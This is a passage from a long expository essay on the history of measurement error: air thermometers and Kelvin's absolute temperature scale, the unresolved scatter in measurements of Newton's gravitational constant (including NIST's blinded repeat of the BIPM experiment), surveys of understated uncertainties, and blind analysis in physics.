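All of them would be right at 0 and 100 °C and read 52.5 at a true 50 °C, and they would agree perfectly. Like the two laboratories with the mislabelled reference bar, they would share an error that comparing them could not reveal. Regnault had not shown that the pressure of air rises linearly with temperature, and he had tested the agreement only up to about 340 °C.

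The test might also have been inconclusive. According to NYU's notes, Chang points out that several types of thermometer might each have passed and yet disagreed with one another, or that none might have passed. Granados Mateo adds that experimenters can always vary another detail, so at some point they have to judge that they have checked enough.

The physicist Ernst Mach later argued that there is no fact about which fluid expands most uniformly, because nobody can say which temperature intervals are equal until people have agreed on a standard fluid. Tal replies that the nineteenth-century choice of air rested on detailed experiments on which thermometers gave reproducible results. That is a good answer to the charge that the choice was arbitrary, but it doesn't fully answer Mach, because an uneven scale could also give reproducible results.

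### A scale that does not depend on the fluid

William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, admired Regnault's work and saw this gap. He wrote in *On an Absolute Thermometric Scale founded on Carnot's Theory* (1848) that the close agreement between gases greatly increased the practical value of the air thermometer. But the scale still depended on one particular substance, so strictly speaking it was only "an arbitrary series of numbered points of reference".

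Thomson's alternative used heat engines. A steam engine takes in heat from a hot boiler, does work, and gives out heat to a cold condenser. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that the work a perfect engine gets from a given amount of heat depends only on the two temperatures, whether the engine runs on steam, air or anything else. Thomson proposed to define the degree by this work, so that a unit of heat descending through any one degree would yield the same amount of work.

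This first definition did not match the air thermometer. From the available data on steam, Thomson found that a degree of the air thermometer yields less work at high temperatures than at low ones. With modern values, 50 °C on an air thermometer would correspond to about 54 degrees on the 1848 scale, even if the two scales agree at 0 and 100. Neither number would be wrong, because the scales define equal steps of temperature differently.

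James Joule's experiments then persuaded Thomson that an engine converts part of the heat into work, which Carnot's theory had denied. Joule and Thomson (1854), in *On the Thermal Effects of Fluids in Motion*, revised the scale. They used *Carnot's function*, written $\mu$, which describes how much work a perfect engine gets from a unit of heat for a very small difference in temperature. It is the same for all substances at a given temperature, so any quantity calculated from it can serve as an absolute temperature. They had found that, very nearly,

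$$\mu = \frac{J}{272.85 + t},$$

where $t$ is the reading of an air thermometer in degrees Celsius and $J$ is the amount of work equivalent to a unit of heat. They therefore chose $J/\mu$ as the absolute temperature $T$. In terms of the heat $Q_1$ that a perfect engine takes in at $T_1$ and the heat $Q_2$ that it gives out at $T_2$, this means

$$\frac{T_1}{T_2} = \frac{Q_1}{Q_2}.$$

An engine working between boiling and freezing water, at about 373 and 273 degrees on this scale, would give out 273 units of heat for every 373 it took in and turn the other 100 into work.

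Joule and Thomson picked this definition partly because it came close to the air thermometer, so the broad agreement between the definition and the thermometer is not independent proof that Regnault had chosen well. But once they had fixed the definition, they could measure the remaining differences by experiment. At 16 °C the formula gives an absolute temperature of 288.85 degrees. Two calculations from their measurements on air gave 289.68 and 288.82, and the modern value is 289.15.

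To find the deviations of real gases, Joule and Thomson forced gas through a porous plug from high pressure to low and measured how much it cooled. An ideal gas, one that obeys the simple gas law exactly, would not cool. In 1862 they reported that air at about 17 °C cooled by 0.0176 °C for each pound per square inch of pressure difference, or about 0.26 °C per atmosphere. Carbon dioxide cooled nearly five times as much. Physicists could use such figures to estimate how far a thermometer containing either gas departs from the absolute scale.

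They needed an ordinary thermometer to measure the cooling, so they had not fully solved the problem of nomic measurement. But this circularity causes little error when the correction is small. If the thermometer's degrees were wrong by 1%, a cooling of 0.26 °C would be wrong by less than 0.003 °C. Chang calls this kind of progress *epistemic iteration*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, scientists start from an imperfect standard, use it to develop a better theory, and use the theory to correct the standard.

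### How the air thermometer fared

*On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer*, a later nineteenth-century paper, treats the practical agreement between Regnault's air thermometers and the absolute scale as established. Thermodynamics explains this agreement, because the absolute scale coincides with the readings of an ideal-gas thermometer and real gases behave more like ideal ones as their pressure falls. According to Rudnyi, metrologists can therefore use a real gas and correct for its departures from the ideal, without building heat engines.

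Better instruments revealed disagreements that Regnault could not have seen. At the International Bureau of Weights and Measures near Paris, Chappuis compared hydrogen, nitrogen and carbon dioxide thermometers in the 1880s. Between 0 and 100 °C, nitrogen differed from hydrogen by up to 0.011 °C, and carbon dioxide differed from nitrogen by up to 0.059 °C. *High Temperatures* calls these deviations certainly systematic. Gases that had been interchangeable to within 0.2 °C were not interchangeable at this finer precision, so the Bureau had to specify one gas, hydrogen, at constant volume and a stated initial pressure.

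Experimenters still faced larger errors at high temperatures. According to *High Temperatures*, any gas that does not easily liquefy would stay within 1 °C of the normal scale at 1,000 °C. Its evidence includes measurements of gold's melting point using nitrogen, oxygen, air, carbon monoxide and carbon dioxide, which ranged from 1,066.5 to 1,067.5 °C. The five gases agreed to within a degree, but all gave results 2 or 3 degrees above the modern value of 1,064.18 °C.

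## Unrecognised uncertainty: the scatter in Newton's gravitational constant

In Newton's theory, two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ a distance $r$ apart attract each other with a force

$$F = \frac{G m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

Physicists have measured the gravitational constant $G$ for more than two centuries, but it is still the least precisely known of the fundamental constants. The best experiments have stated uncertainties of about 12 parts per million (ppm), yet the results of the past few decades spread over about 550 ppm. Regnault's mercury thermometers disagreed because of their glass, but nobody has found a comparable explanation for the scatter in $G$.

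### How a torsion balance works

Astronomers cannot get $G$ from orbits, because a planet's motion depends only on $G$ multiplied by the mass of the Sun. To separate the two, someone has to measure the attraction between masses small enough to weigh, and that attraction is tiny. *New determination of the gravitational constant G* (Lu, 2020) points out that gravity in a hydrogen atom is 39 orders of magnitude weaker than the electric force. No one can shield an experiment from gravity, so every nearby object also pulls on the apparatus.

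Henry Cavendish published the first good measurement in 1798, using a torsion balance. A beam of length $L$ hangs from a thin wire at its centre and carries a small ball at each end. Cavendish placed a heavy ball of mass $M$ near each small one, on opposite sides of the beam, so that both attractions turned the beam in the same direction. It turns through a small angle $\theta$, until the twisted wire pushes back just as hard. To convert the angle into a torque (a turning force), the experimenter needs the stiffness of the wire, which follows from the time $T$ that the beam takes to swing freely back and forth. If we neglect the mass of the beam and the pull of each heavy ball on the more distant small one,

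$$G = \frac{2\pi^2 L r^2 \theta}{M T^2}.$$

The mass of the small balls cancels. The distance $r$ between the centres of a heavy ball and its small neighbour is squared, so an error of 10 ppm in $r$ changes $G$ by 20 ppm. If $r$ is 10 centimetres, a 10 ppm error is one micrometre.

The wire also causes errors because it is slightly *anelastic*, which means that its stiffness depends on how quickly it twists. Its stiffness during a swing therefore differs slightly from its stiffness under a steady pull. Some experimenters time how much the swing speeds up or slows down when they move the heavy masses, instead of measuring the angle. In 1995 Kazuaki Kuroda showed that anelasticity biases this *time-of-swing* method too, making the measured $G$ too large by a fraction of about $1/(\pi q)$. Here $q$ is the quality factor, which is higher for a wire that loses less energy per swing. A quality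 factor of 2,000 gives an error of about 160 ppm.

Two other methods keep the wire from twisting. In the *servo* method, a voltage on nearby electrodes holds the beam still against gravity, and the experimenter calculates the torque from electrical measurements. *Measurement of Newton's Constant Using a Torsion Balance with Angular Acceleration Feedback* describes the other method, *angular-acceleration feedback*, in which the balance sits on a turntable that speeds up and slows down to keep the wire untwisted. The turntable's acceleration gives $G$. Both methods largely remove the problem of anelasticity, but they depend on other calibrations that can go wrong.

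### Sixteen results that do not fit together

*Shades of Dark Uncertainty and Consensus Value for the Newtonian Constant* (Merkatas, Toman and colleagues, 2019) analyses sixteen modern results. The table below lists them in order of size, in units of 10<sup>−11</sup> cubic metres per kilogram per second squared, and the rest of the section omits these units. Each label gives the laboratory and the year. The last column shows how far each result lies from the weighted mean of all sixteen, 6.67429, as a multiple of the result's own stated uncertainty.

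| Experiment | $G$ | Standard uncertainty | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| LENS-14 | 6.67191 | 0.00099 | −2.4 |
| HUST-05 | 6.67222 | 0.00087 | −2.4 |
| NIST-82 | 6.67248 | 0.00043 | −4.2 |
| JILA-10 | 6.67260 | 0.00025 | −6.8 |
| TR&D-96 | 6.67290 | 0.00050 | −2.8 |
| HUST-09 | 6.67349 | 0.00018 | −4.4 |
| MSL-03 | 6.67387 | 0.00027 | −1.6 |
| LANL-97 | 6.67398 | 0.00070 | −0.4 |
| HUST-TOS-18 | 6.674184 | 0.000078 | −1.3 |
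| UWup-02 | 6.67422 | 0.00098 | −0.1 |
| UZur-06 | 6.67425 | 0.00012 | −0.3 |
| UWash-00 | 6.674255 | 0.000092 | −0.4 |
| UCI-14 | 6.67435 | 0.00013 | +0.5 |
| HUST-AAF-18 | 6.674484 | 0.000078 | +2.5 |
| BIPM-14 | 6.67554 | 0.00016 | +7.8 |
| BIPM-01 | 6.67559 | 0.00027 | +4.8 |

If the stated uncertainties were right, we would expect about one of the sixteen to lie more than two uncertainties from the mean. Nine do. To express the scatter as one number, statisticians square the last column and add it up:

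$$Q = \sum_j \left(\frac{G_j - \bar{G}}{u_j}\right)^2 = 198$$

With sixteen results and one fitted mean there are 15 *degrees of freedom*, so $Q$ should come out near 15, and chance would push it above 25 only one time in twenty. The *Birge ratio*, after the same Raymond Birge who recommended a value for the speed of light, is

$$R_B = \sqrt{\frac{Q}{n-1}} = \sqrt{\frac{198}{15}} = 3.6.$$

Roughly speaking, the results scatter 3.6 times as much as they should. BIPM-14 and JILA-10 contribute more than half of $Q$, but leaving both out only lowers the ratio to 2.6.

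Merkatas and colleagues note that either the experiments measured different quantities or their uncertainty budgets were incomplete. Michael Thompson and Stephen Ellison named the missing uncertainty *dark uncertainty* because it shows up only when someone compares independent results.

### Where to put the missing uncertainty

CODATA, the international committee that recommends values for the constants, multiplies every stated uncertainty by the same factor, chosen to bring each result within two enlarged uncertainties of the mean. For these sixteen results the factor is 3.9. One experiment, BIPM-14, determines it, because its result lies 7.8 stated uncertainties from the mean, which is two uncertainties after enlargement. Merkatas and colleagues think this rule is too strict, because even if all sixteen stated uncertainties were correct, there would be a 53% chance that at least one result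 lay more than two uncertainties from the mean.

Multiplying every uncertainty by the same factor assumes that every laboratory understated its uncertainty in the same proportion. The relative weights of the results don't change, so the mean stays at 6.67429. Two 2018 results from one laboratory at HUST, a university in Wuhan, carry 47% of the total weight because their stated uncertainties are the smallest, although they differ from each other by 2.7 sigma. The recommended value is therefore less of a consensus among sixteen experiments than it appears. The multiplication also enlarges the uncertainty of UWup-02, which lies almost exactly on the mean, from an already cautious 0.00098 to 0.0038.

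A *random-effects model*, common in medicine, adds the same extra variance to every result instead. Each measured value is

$$G_j = G + \lambda_j + \varepsilon_j,$$

where $\varepsilon_j$ is the error that the laboratory allowed for and $\lambda_j$ is a hidden shift particular to that experiment. The shifts come from a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, whose standard deviation $\tau$ is the dark uncertainty. One common procedure gives $\tau = 0.00056$. The uncertainty of each 2018 HUST result then grows about sevenfold, from 0.000078 to 0.00057, while that of UWup-02 rises only from 0.00098 to 0.00113. The two HUST results drop to 17% of the weight, and the mean falls to 6.67399.

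This model treats the laboratories more evenly, but it assumes that their hidden errors were of similar size and as likely to raise the result as to lower it. It adds the same dark uncertainty to UZur-06, which is in the middle of the results, as to BIPM-14. It also cannot show whether $\lambda_j$ is a mistake in the apparatus or a real difference in the quantity, because both would enter the equation in the same way.

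Merkatas and colleagues therefore propose several "shades" of dark uncertainty, with larger amounts for results far from the consensus. They explain the idea with dice. If someone picks a six-sided die with probability 2/3 or a twelve-sided one with probability 1/3, and rolls a four, the probability that the die has six sides is 80%. Similarly, they use each result to estimate how likely it is to belong to a group with little hidden error or to a group with a lot. Their model's estimate of G is 6.67408 × 10⁻¹¹ m³ kg⁻¹ s⁻².

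| Treatment | $G$ | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Stated uncertainties as they are | 6.67429 | 0.00004 |
| All multiplied by 3.9 | 6.67429 | 0.00015 |
| Same extra variance for all | 6.67399 | 0.00025 |
| Different shades | 6.67408 | 0.00024 |

The shades model suits data with a good central group and some stray results. But it assumes that results near the consensus deserve more trust, and measurements of the speed of light in the 1930s show how that assumption can fail. The model is also very flexible. With only two shades it has 19 unknowns for 16 results, so its estimates depend a good deal on its prior assumptions.

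The data are too few to choose between these treatments with much confidence. Kumar (2026), in *Covariance scaling and a dual-mode torque diagnostic*, found that a common factor fits the sixteen results somewhat better than a common extra variance, but not by enough to rule out the extra variance. None of these methods would detect an error shared by all sixteen experiments.

### Mistakes that came to light later

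Some of the missing uncertainty has turned out to be ordinary mistakes. Merkatas and colleagues trace how several of the values changed after publication:

- **HUST-05.** The group first published 6.6699 ± 0.0007 in 1999. It had not corrected for the air that the heavy masses displaced, or for their uneven density. With both corrections the value became 6.6723, and CODATA later lowered it slightly for anelasticity.
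- **UWash-00.** The team had overlooked a small mass at the top of the fibre, which accelerated along with the turntable. The correction raised $G$ by 6 ppm.
- **JILA-10.** Two effects of the pendulum bob's rotation had been miscalculated. They partly cancelled, but correcting them moved the result from 6.67234 ± 0.00014 to 6.67260 ± 0.00025.
- **BIPM-14.** The team had applied a correction for uneven density twice. Removing the extra one raised the value from 6.67545 to 6.67554.

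Correction moved the 1999 HUST value by more than three times its stated uncertainty, so one or two omissions can produce errors as large as the scatter. The other corrections were much smaller. The BIPM correction also moved the result further from the rest, which is some evidence that the team did not make it to improve agreement. The Birge ratio is still 3.6 after all these corrections.

### Repeating the French experiment

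The two highest values in the table come from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM). The Bureau measured $G$ with two methods in one apparatus, then rebuilt most of the apparatus and repeated both measurements. The methods agreed within their uncertainties both times, and the combined results were 6.67559 and 6.67554. Yet both results are well above almost all the other values.

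In 2016 the Bureau shipped the second balance to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in Gaithersburg, Maryland, where Stephan Schlamminger led a ten-year effort to repeat the measurement. Schlamminger told The Debrief's *Sealed in an Envelope for a Decade* that nobody had repeated a $G$ experiment before. According to Scientific American's *One scientist's 10-year quest to calculate the strength of gravity*, the NIST team did replace the disk that carries the inner masses, because its faces had to be exactly parallel, and rewrite the control software.

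Four metal cylinders stand on a rotating carousel. Inside it, four smaller ones sit on a disk that hangs from a copper-beryllium ribbon about as thick as a human hair, all in a vacuum chamber. In the *free-deflection* mode, Cavendish's method, the outer cylinders pull the disk round and the team measures the angle. In the servo mode, a voltage $V$ on electrodes next to the inner masses stops the disk from turning. The electrical torque is then

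$$N = \frac{1}{2}\frac{dC}{d\theta}V^2,$$

where $dC/d\theta$ is the rate at which the electrodes' capacitance changes with angle. The gravitational signal with copper masses is about 31 billionths of a newton metre, roughly the torque from a weight of 3 micrograms at the end of a one-metre arm. The team ran both modes with copper masses and again with sapphire ones, in case the material mattered.

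Schlamminger knew the French value and worried about drifting towards it, as Birge suspected earlier physicists had done when measuring the speed of light. In *'One of the great unresolved embarrassments of physics'* he calls this "intellectual phase locking". To guard against it, his colleague Patrick Abbott subtracted a secret number from the recorded weights of some of the masses and sealed the number in an envelope. Because the calculated value of $G$ depends on those masses, the team could check whether its data were consistent with each other without knowing what value they gave.

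According to NIST, Schlamminger was about to open the envelope in 2022 but held back after noticing an effect of air pressure. Pumps cannot remove all the air from the chamber, and a slight temperature difference makes the remaining gas exert a torque on the balance. He opened the envelope on 11 July 2024, during a conference talk. The number inside had to be large and negative to match the French value, and it was negative but too large.

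Refractor's *10-year experiment reveals why gravity is so hard to measure* reports that the team published 6.67387 ± 0.00038 in *Metrologia* in April 2026, after nearly two more years of analysis. (NIST's online abstract for Schlamminger, Chao and colleagues' *Redetermination of the Gravitational Constant with the BIPM torsion balance at NIST* (2026) lists 6.67366 ± 0.00020, apparently from an earlier draft.) The envelope protected only the work done before July 2024, not the analysis that followed.

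NIST says its result is 0.0235% below the French one. The gap is 0.025% when measured from the corrected French value of 6.67554, which is 4 sigma if the two experiments share no errors and more if they do. The NIST result is only about 1 sigma below CODATA's recommended 6.67430 ± 0.00015.

NIST describes the copper and sapphire results as virtually identical. The four values that Kumar quotes from the *Metrologia* paper are less tidy:

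| Masses | Servo mode | Free deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Copper | 6.67364 ± 0.00015 | 6.67402 ± 0.00020 |
| Sapphire | 6.67264 ± 0.00025 | 6.67364 ± 0.00063 |

In servo mode, the copper and sapphire results differ by 150 ppm, more than 3 sigma if their errors are independent. The team added dark uncertainty to its own budget in response, which is one reason the final uncertainty is more than twice the French one. They call this "a more complete accounting of systematic limits" in a passage quoted in Starts With Bang's *A new experiment deepens the physics mystery over "big G"* (2026). That seems fair, since a laboratory that can see scatter in its own results has little reason to leave it out of the uncertainty.

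The gas torque is probably too small to explain the French error fully, though it is the obvious candidate. At NIST it was about 1.4 piconewton metres (pN m, trillionths of a newton metre), or 45 ppm of the copper signal, while the two laboratories' results differ by 250 ppm. Nobody knows enough about the temperatures and pressures at Sèvres to calculate the effect there, but Schlamminger told The Debrief that, by his estimates, it is unlikely to account for the whole difference.

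### What the repetition can show

Because both laboratories used the same balance, an error built into its design would affect both, like the mislabelled reference bar, and comparing their results could not reveal it. The two modes measure the torque differently but use the same masses in the same positions, so an error in a distance shifts both results. The agreement between modes at Sèvres was therefore weaker support for the French value than it appeared.

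Assuming that $G$ is the same in both places, the disagreement means that at least one laboratory made an error larger than it allowed for. The difference must come from something that changed, whether the surroundings, the replaced parts, the measured dimensions or the analysis. But we can't tell from the comparison which laboratory is wrong. NIST's value is closer to CODATA's, but preferring it for that reason would bring back the bias that the envelope was meant to prevent.

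Kumar has proposed an explanation for a smaller discrepancy, the gap between NIST's two modes. The torque in free deflection exceeded that in servo mode by 1.7, 1.4 and 2.0 pN m in three runs with copper, and by 2.1 pN m with sapphire. Sapphire is less than half as dense as copper and gives less than half the signal. If one mode had a calibration error of a fixed percentage, the gap for sapphire should also have been less than half as large. Kumar finds that a constant extra torque of 1.92 ± 0.22 pN m fits all four differences well ($\chi^2$ of 1.1 on 3 degrees of freedom, against 12.1 for a fixed percentage).

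This is one author's reading of four numbers from one apparatus, and it treats their errors as independent, which they probably are not. It doesn't identify the source of the torque or the mode at fault. A shift of about 61 ppm for copper would explain only a quarter of the gap with Sèvres. But anyone with a balance of this type could test this reading by changing the distance between the masses. A constant torque should matter less as the signal grows, while a percentage error would stay the same.

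### Why few physicists think that G varies

Judging by the scatter alone, the experiments may have measured different things. $G$ might change with time or place, or Newton's law might fail under some laboratory conditions. Merkatas and colleagues mention a proposal by Klein that explains the stray values with modified Newtonian dynamics, a rival theory in which gravity departs from Newton's law at very small accelerations. In 2015 another group reported that the measured values rise and fall every 5.9 years, in step with small changes in the length of the day. *Recent measurements of the gravitational constant as a function of time* (2015) compiled the results, with additions and corrections, by the dates on which the experimenters took their data, and the pattern became much weaker.

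A change in $G$ over time would also show in astronomical observations. If $G$ slowly fell by 0.025%, the Earth's orbit would widen and the year would lengthen by 0.05%, or more than four hours. Variation from place to place is not a much better explanation, since results from the United States alone run from 6.67248 to 6.67435, a wider range than the gap between the Sèvres and Gaithersburg results. In Science News' *A new measurement reveals gravity is still hard to pin down*, Michael Ross, a physicist at the University of Washington who did not take part in the NIST work, said that a real variation would completely break physics. Overlooked errors could explain the scatter without any change to physics, and experimenters have already found several.

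Even if $G$ varied, unrecognised errors would still be needed to explain the scatter. The two HUST results of 2018 differ by 45 ppm although they came from one laboratory, and NIST's two modes differ by 57 ppm with the same copper masses in the same vacuum chamber.

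## How often stated uncertainties prove too small

Gravity is unusually hard to measure, so the scatter in $G$ may not be typical of physics. To judge how surprising a disagreement of several sigma should be, we need to know how often measurements of many other quantities have disagreed by that much.

Experimenters measuring the distance from the Earth to the Sun usually understated their uncertainty. Stigler (1996), in *Statistics and the Question of Standards*, reprints fifteen values dating from 1895 to 1961, each with the experimenter's own estimate of its possible range. Every value after the first falls outside the range given for the one before it. This test is slightly too strict, because the later value has errors too, but the modern value, 92.956 million miles, falls inside only two of the fifteen ranges.

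Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff made a more systematic comparison in 1986 (*Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, reprinted 2002). They checked how often the accepted value fell outside an estimate's 98% confidence interval, which should happen 2% of the time. Among 306 estimates of particle properties, it happened 7% of the time. In seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%.

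Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes a graph of speed-of-light measurements by year. The results cluster around one value for many years and then jump to another, often many error bars away. The graph has two such jumps.

### A survey of 41,000 measurements

Bailey (2017), in *Not Normal*, analysed about 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from particle physics, nuclear physics, medical research and comparisons between laboratories. In the laboratory comparisons, each laboratory measures the same object or sample without knowing the expected value or the other results. Bailey required at least five apparently independent measurements of each quantity and used the results as first published. He then calculated the disagreement, in sigma, between every pair of measurements of the same quantity. He assumed no covariance, which understates the disagreement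 between results that share an error.

The table gives the share of pairs that disagreed by more than 1, 2, 5 and 10 sigma. The constants are an extra set of seven that includes $G$, and the stable particles are a subset of the particle data.

| Data | Over 1 | Over 2 | Over 5 | Over 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal curve | 32% | 4.6% | 0.00006% | practically 0 |
| Stable particles | 31% | 9.1% | 0.7% | 0.05% |
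| Medical research | 47% | 18% | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Particle physics | 41% | 16% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 38% | 16% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 42% | 22% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Laboratory comparisons | 58% | 35% | 12% | 4.2% |

In particle physics, pairs of measurements disagree by more than 5 sigma about 40,000 times as often as a normal distribution predicts. The share of measurements that are wrong is smaller than the share of pairs that disagree, because one wildly wrong result among ten produces disagreement in 9 of the 45 pairs. Halving the rate of disagreement to account for this still leaves it thousands of times higher than predicted.

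Multiplying every uncertainty by a common factor, such as the Birge ratio, would not account for the largest disagreements. A factor of about 1.2 would explain why 41% of particle-physics pairs differ by more than 1 sigma. But a normal curve widened by that much puts only one pair in 26,000 above 5 sigma, and Bailey found one in 42. Physicists seem to judge the usual size of their errors fairly well, and may even overstate it slightly. The excess of large disagreements comes from occasional errors far larger than the stated uncertainty.

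Bailey gives some examples. For the first five years of the Large Electron Positron collider (LEP) near Geneva, nobody realised that current leaking from nearby electric railways was changing the collider's magnetic field and affecting measurements of a particle's mass. In 1996 Germany's national metrology institute published a value of $G$ that was 50 sigma from the accepted one, and it took eight years to trace the error to an assumption about an electrostatic device. At NIST, a ring that held radioactive samples in position slipped slowly over 35 years and spoiled several half-life measurements.

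His explanation for the pattern is that experimenters find hidden errors by changing the conditions and seeing whether the result moves. Large errors are more likely to show up, but few of these checks are truly independent. In his model, the chance of a disagreement larger than $z$ sigma falls roughly as $1/z^\nu$ for large $z$, with

$$\nu = N - 1 + \alpha,$$

where $N$ is the effective number of independent measurements used as checks and $\alpha$ describes how quickly possible errors become rarer as they get larger. The particle data fit $\nu \approx 2.75$, so $N$ must be small. The model is plausible, but other mechanisms could produce similar curves.

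Modern physicists do not seem to be much better at estimating their uncertainties. In Bailey's data, leaving out results from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. *Underestimation of Hubble constant error bars* (2024) argues that respected specialists in astronomy in the 1970s were just as convinced as today's that their error estimates were right. Recent measurements of stable particles did agree better, as did measurements of physical standards by six leading national laboratories, which share methods and compare results regularly. Even in the best cases like these, Bailey puts the rate of 5-sigma outliers at about 0.1%, and shared methods can also hide shared errors.

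### Results that agree too well

*Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics* describes the opposite mistake, in which analysts compare their result with the accepted value, look for errors if it disagrees, and stop once it agrees. Birge suspected that people measuring the speed of light had done the same.

Suppose a quantity's accepted value is 100 and its true value is 103. One analyst makes only one mistake, which lowers the result by 3, and publishes the result of 100. Another also makes only one mistake, which raises the result by 3, but on getting 106 looks for the mistake, corrects it and publishes 103. The two published results average 101.5, which is too close to the accepted value, even though the only correction was valid.

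Some cases are hard to explain in any other way. In 1915 Einstein and de Haas measured the electron's g-factor, which relates its magnetism to its rotation. They expected 1 and got 1.02 ± 0.10, but the correct value is about 2. Jeng recounts that Samuel Barnett had found 2.0 and 2.3 around the same time. After hearing of Einstein and de Haas's result, Barnett repeated the work and reported a value between 1.1 and 1.4.

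Statistical evidence from larger sets of results is weaker. Henrion and Fischhoff examined several sets, including one of measurements of the ratio between two versions of the ohm that should have been equal. Those results were so close to 1 that chance would produce such close agreement only once in 200 times, but finding one such set among several is less surprising than that figure suggests. Bailey found that physics results published close together in time agree better than results published further apart. He notes that either expectations or common methods could cause this.

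*Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses an earlier review of measurements of four particle properties. The results agreed better with the averages accepted at the time than with today's values, with $\chi^2$, the sum of squared disagreements, about half as large. The review did not firmly attribute this to bias. The largest shifts in the results also came with large gains in accuracy, which suggests a change of technique.

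The best-known story of this kind is about Robert Millikan's measurement of the electron's charge, which was 0.6%, or three standard deviations, too low because he used a faulty value for the viscosity of air. The physicist Richard Feynman said in 1974 that later results rose only gradually towards the right value because experimenters looked harder for errors when their results were far above Millikan's. But anyone who repeated the oil-drop experiment with the same viscosity would have got a similar answer without any bias. And according to a timeline cited in *Generalized Universal Inference on Risk Minimizers* (2024), estimates after 1931 were all quite close to the modern value, so the rise cannot have lasted very long.

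Clustering around accepted values is therefore real, but it's often unclear how much of it comes from researchers' expectations. Astronomers have a similar problem with measurements of the distance to the Large Magellanic Cloud, a nearby galaxy. *A Problem with the Clustering of Recent Measures of the Distance* (2007) points out that an investigator can choose among many reasonable inputs, corrections and data cuts, and may unconsciously favor those that give the popular value.

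### Hiding the answer

*Blinding* means hiding the final number from the analysts until they have finalized the analysis. *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early example by Frank Dunnington, who measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. The result depended on an angle in the apparatus, which he did not measure accurately until he had finished the analysis and was ready to publish.

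When the result is a single number, a colleague or a computer can add a secret offset to it. NIST did a version of this with its sealed envelope, applying the offset to the masses. In a search for a new particle, the team can hide the part of the data where the particle would appear and choose its selection rules using the rest. On some teams, a few people also secretly insert fake signals to test whether the analysts find them and treat them properly.

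William Fairbank's group reported signs of free quarks, particles with a third of the electron's charge that nobody had seen in isolation. The group had measured charges of −0.343, 0.001 and +0.328 on small niobium spheres, in units of the electron's charge, very close to −1/3, 0 and +1/3. The physicist Luis Alvarez noticed how many corrections and decisions about which runs to keep had gone into the result, and suggested a blind analysis, which the group did using a hidden offset. The blind values were +0.189 ± 0.02 and +0.253 ± 0.02, which fit neither quarks nor any other major theory. According to *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016), the group published no further results on free quarks.

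This example also shows the limits of blinding. If there are no free quarks, the charges should have been zero, but the blind values differ from zero by more than nine times their stated uncertainties. The offset removed the agreement with the theory but not the errors in the measurement. Blinding also cannot correct a bad calibration, a wrong theory or an error in a reference value that every laboratory shares.

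Analysts can still introduce bias after they see the answer. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* gives an unwritten rule that nothing should change after unblinding unless people would think you stupid for not changing it. Its example of such an exception is a dark matter search in which every candidate turns up at midnight between the first Saturday and Sunday of the month. It also recommends that groups analysing the same data decide beforehand how to present a joint result, so that nobody chooses among the answers after seeing them.

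Blinding takes time and can make systematic errors harder to find, because the hidden data may contain clues to them. The right method varies between experiments, and *Blinding for precision scattering experiments* (2023) adds that it should keep anyone from accidentally releasing a result before the analysis is final. For a disputed quantity with a well-known accepted value, blinding usually seems worth these drawbacks.

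### What a 5-sigma disagreement is worth

Particle physicists' threshold for a discovery is 5 sigma, which means a chance of at most 3 in 10 million that background alone would fluctuate upwards by as much as the observed effect (Lyons 2013, *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*). The chance is twice as large for a difference in either direction. The convention goes back to the 1960s, when physicists searched huge numbers of graphs for bumps that might be new particles. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes an estimate from that period that chance alone should produce several 4-sigma and hundreds of 3-sigma bumps every year.

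The high threshold also gives some protection against underestimated errors. If systematic errors dominate and the stated uncertainty is half what it should be, an apparent 6-sigma effect is really 3 sigma, as *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics* (2014) notes. But the threshold alone can't distinguish a new phenomenon from a hidden error, because we also need to know how common each is.

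Suppose two methods that should give the same value disagree by more than 5 sigma. Call this disagreement $D$, and let $N$ be the hypothesis that a new phenomenon makes the methods differ. Bayes' theorem gives the odds:

$$\frac{P(N \mid D)}{P(\text{not } N \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid N)}{P(D \mid \text{not } N)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(\text{not } N)}$$

For illustration, take prior odds of 1 to 1,000 for a new phenomenon, and assume generously that it would always produce a disagreement this large. If only normally distributed errors could produce the disagreement otherwise, $P(D \mid \text{not } N)$ is $5.7 \times 10^{-7}$, and the odds become about 1,750 to 1 in favour of a new phenomenon. Bailey's rates give very different answers:

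| Rate of 5-sigma disagreements without a new phenomenon | Odds |
|---|---|
| Normal curve, 0.00006% | 1,750 to 1 in favour |
| Best national laboratories, about 0.1% | even |
| Stable particles, 0.7% | 7 to 1 against |
| Particle physics, 2.4% | 24 to 1 against |
| Fundamental constants, 7.8% | 78 to 1 against |

With the particle-physics rate, the probability of a new phenomenon is only 4%, though this is still 40 times what it was before the disagreement. This probability also depends on the prior. Someone who began with a 5% probability of a new phenomenon would end with odds of about 2 to 1 in favour.

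A larger disagreement helps surprisingly little. At 10 sigma the particle-physics rate falls from 2.4% to 0.4%, so with the original prior the odds against a new phenomenon are still 4:1. Searching for errors can help more. If further checks would expose 90% of hidden errors, and the 5-sigma disagreement remains after them, the odds fall from 24:1 to 2.4:1. But this requires checks that can find errors the original experimenters missed, and repeating the measurement with the same calibration or theory may not find them.

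## A more sensitive method against an established value: the proton radius

In 2010 physicists measured the proton's radius with a new method and got a result about 4% smaller than the accepted value. Two older methods, spectroscopy of ordinary hydrogen and electron scattering, had both given a radius of about 0.88 femtometres (fm, millionths of a billionth of a metre). The new method gave 0.84 fm with a tenth of the uncertainty. Most physicists now accept the smaller value, but they still don't know why the older measurements were too large.

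### The radius as a slope

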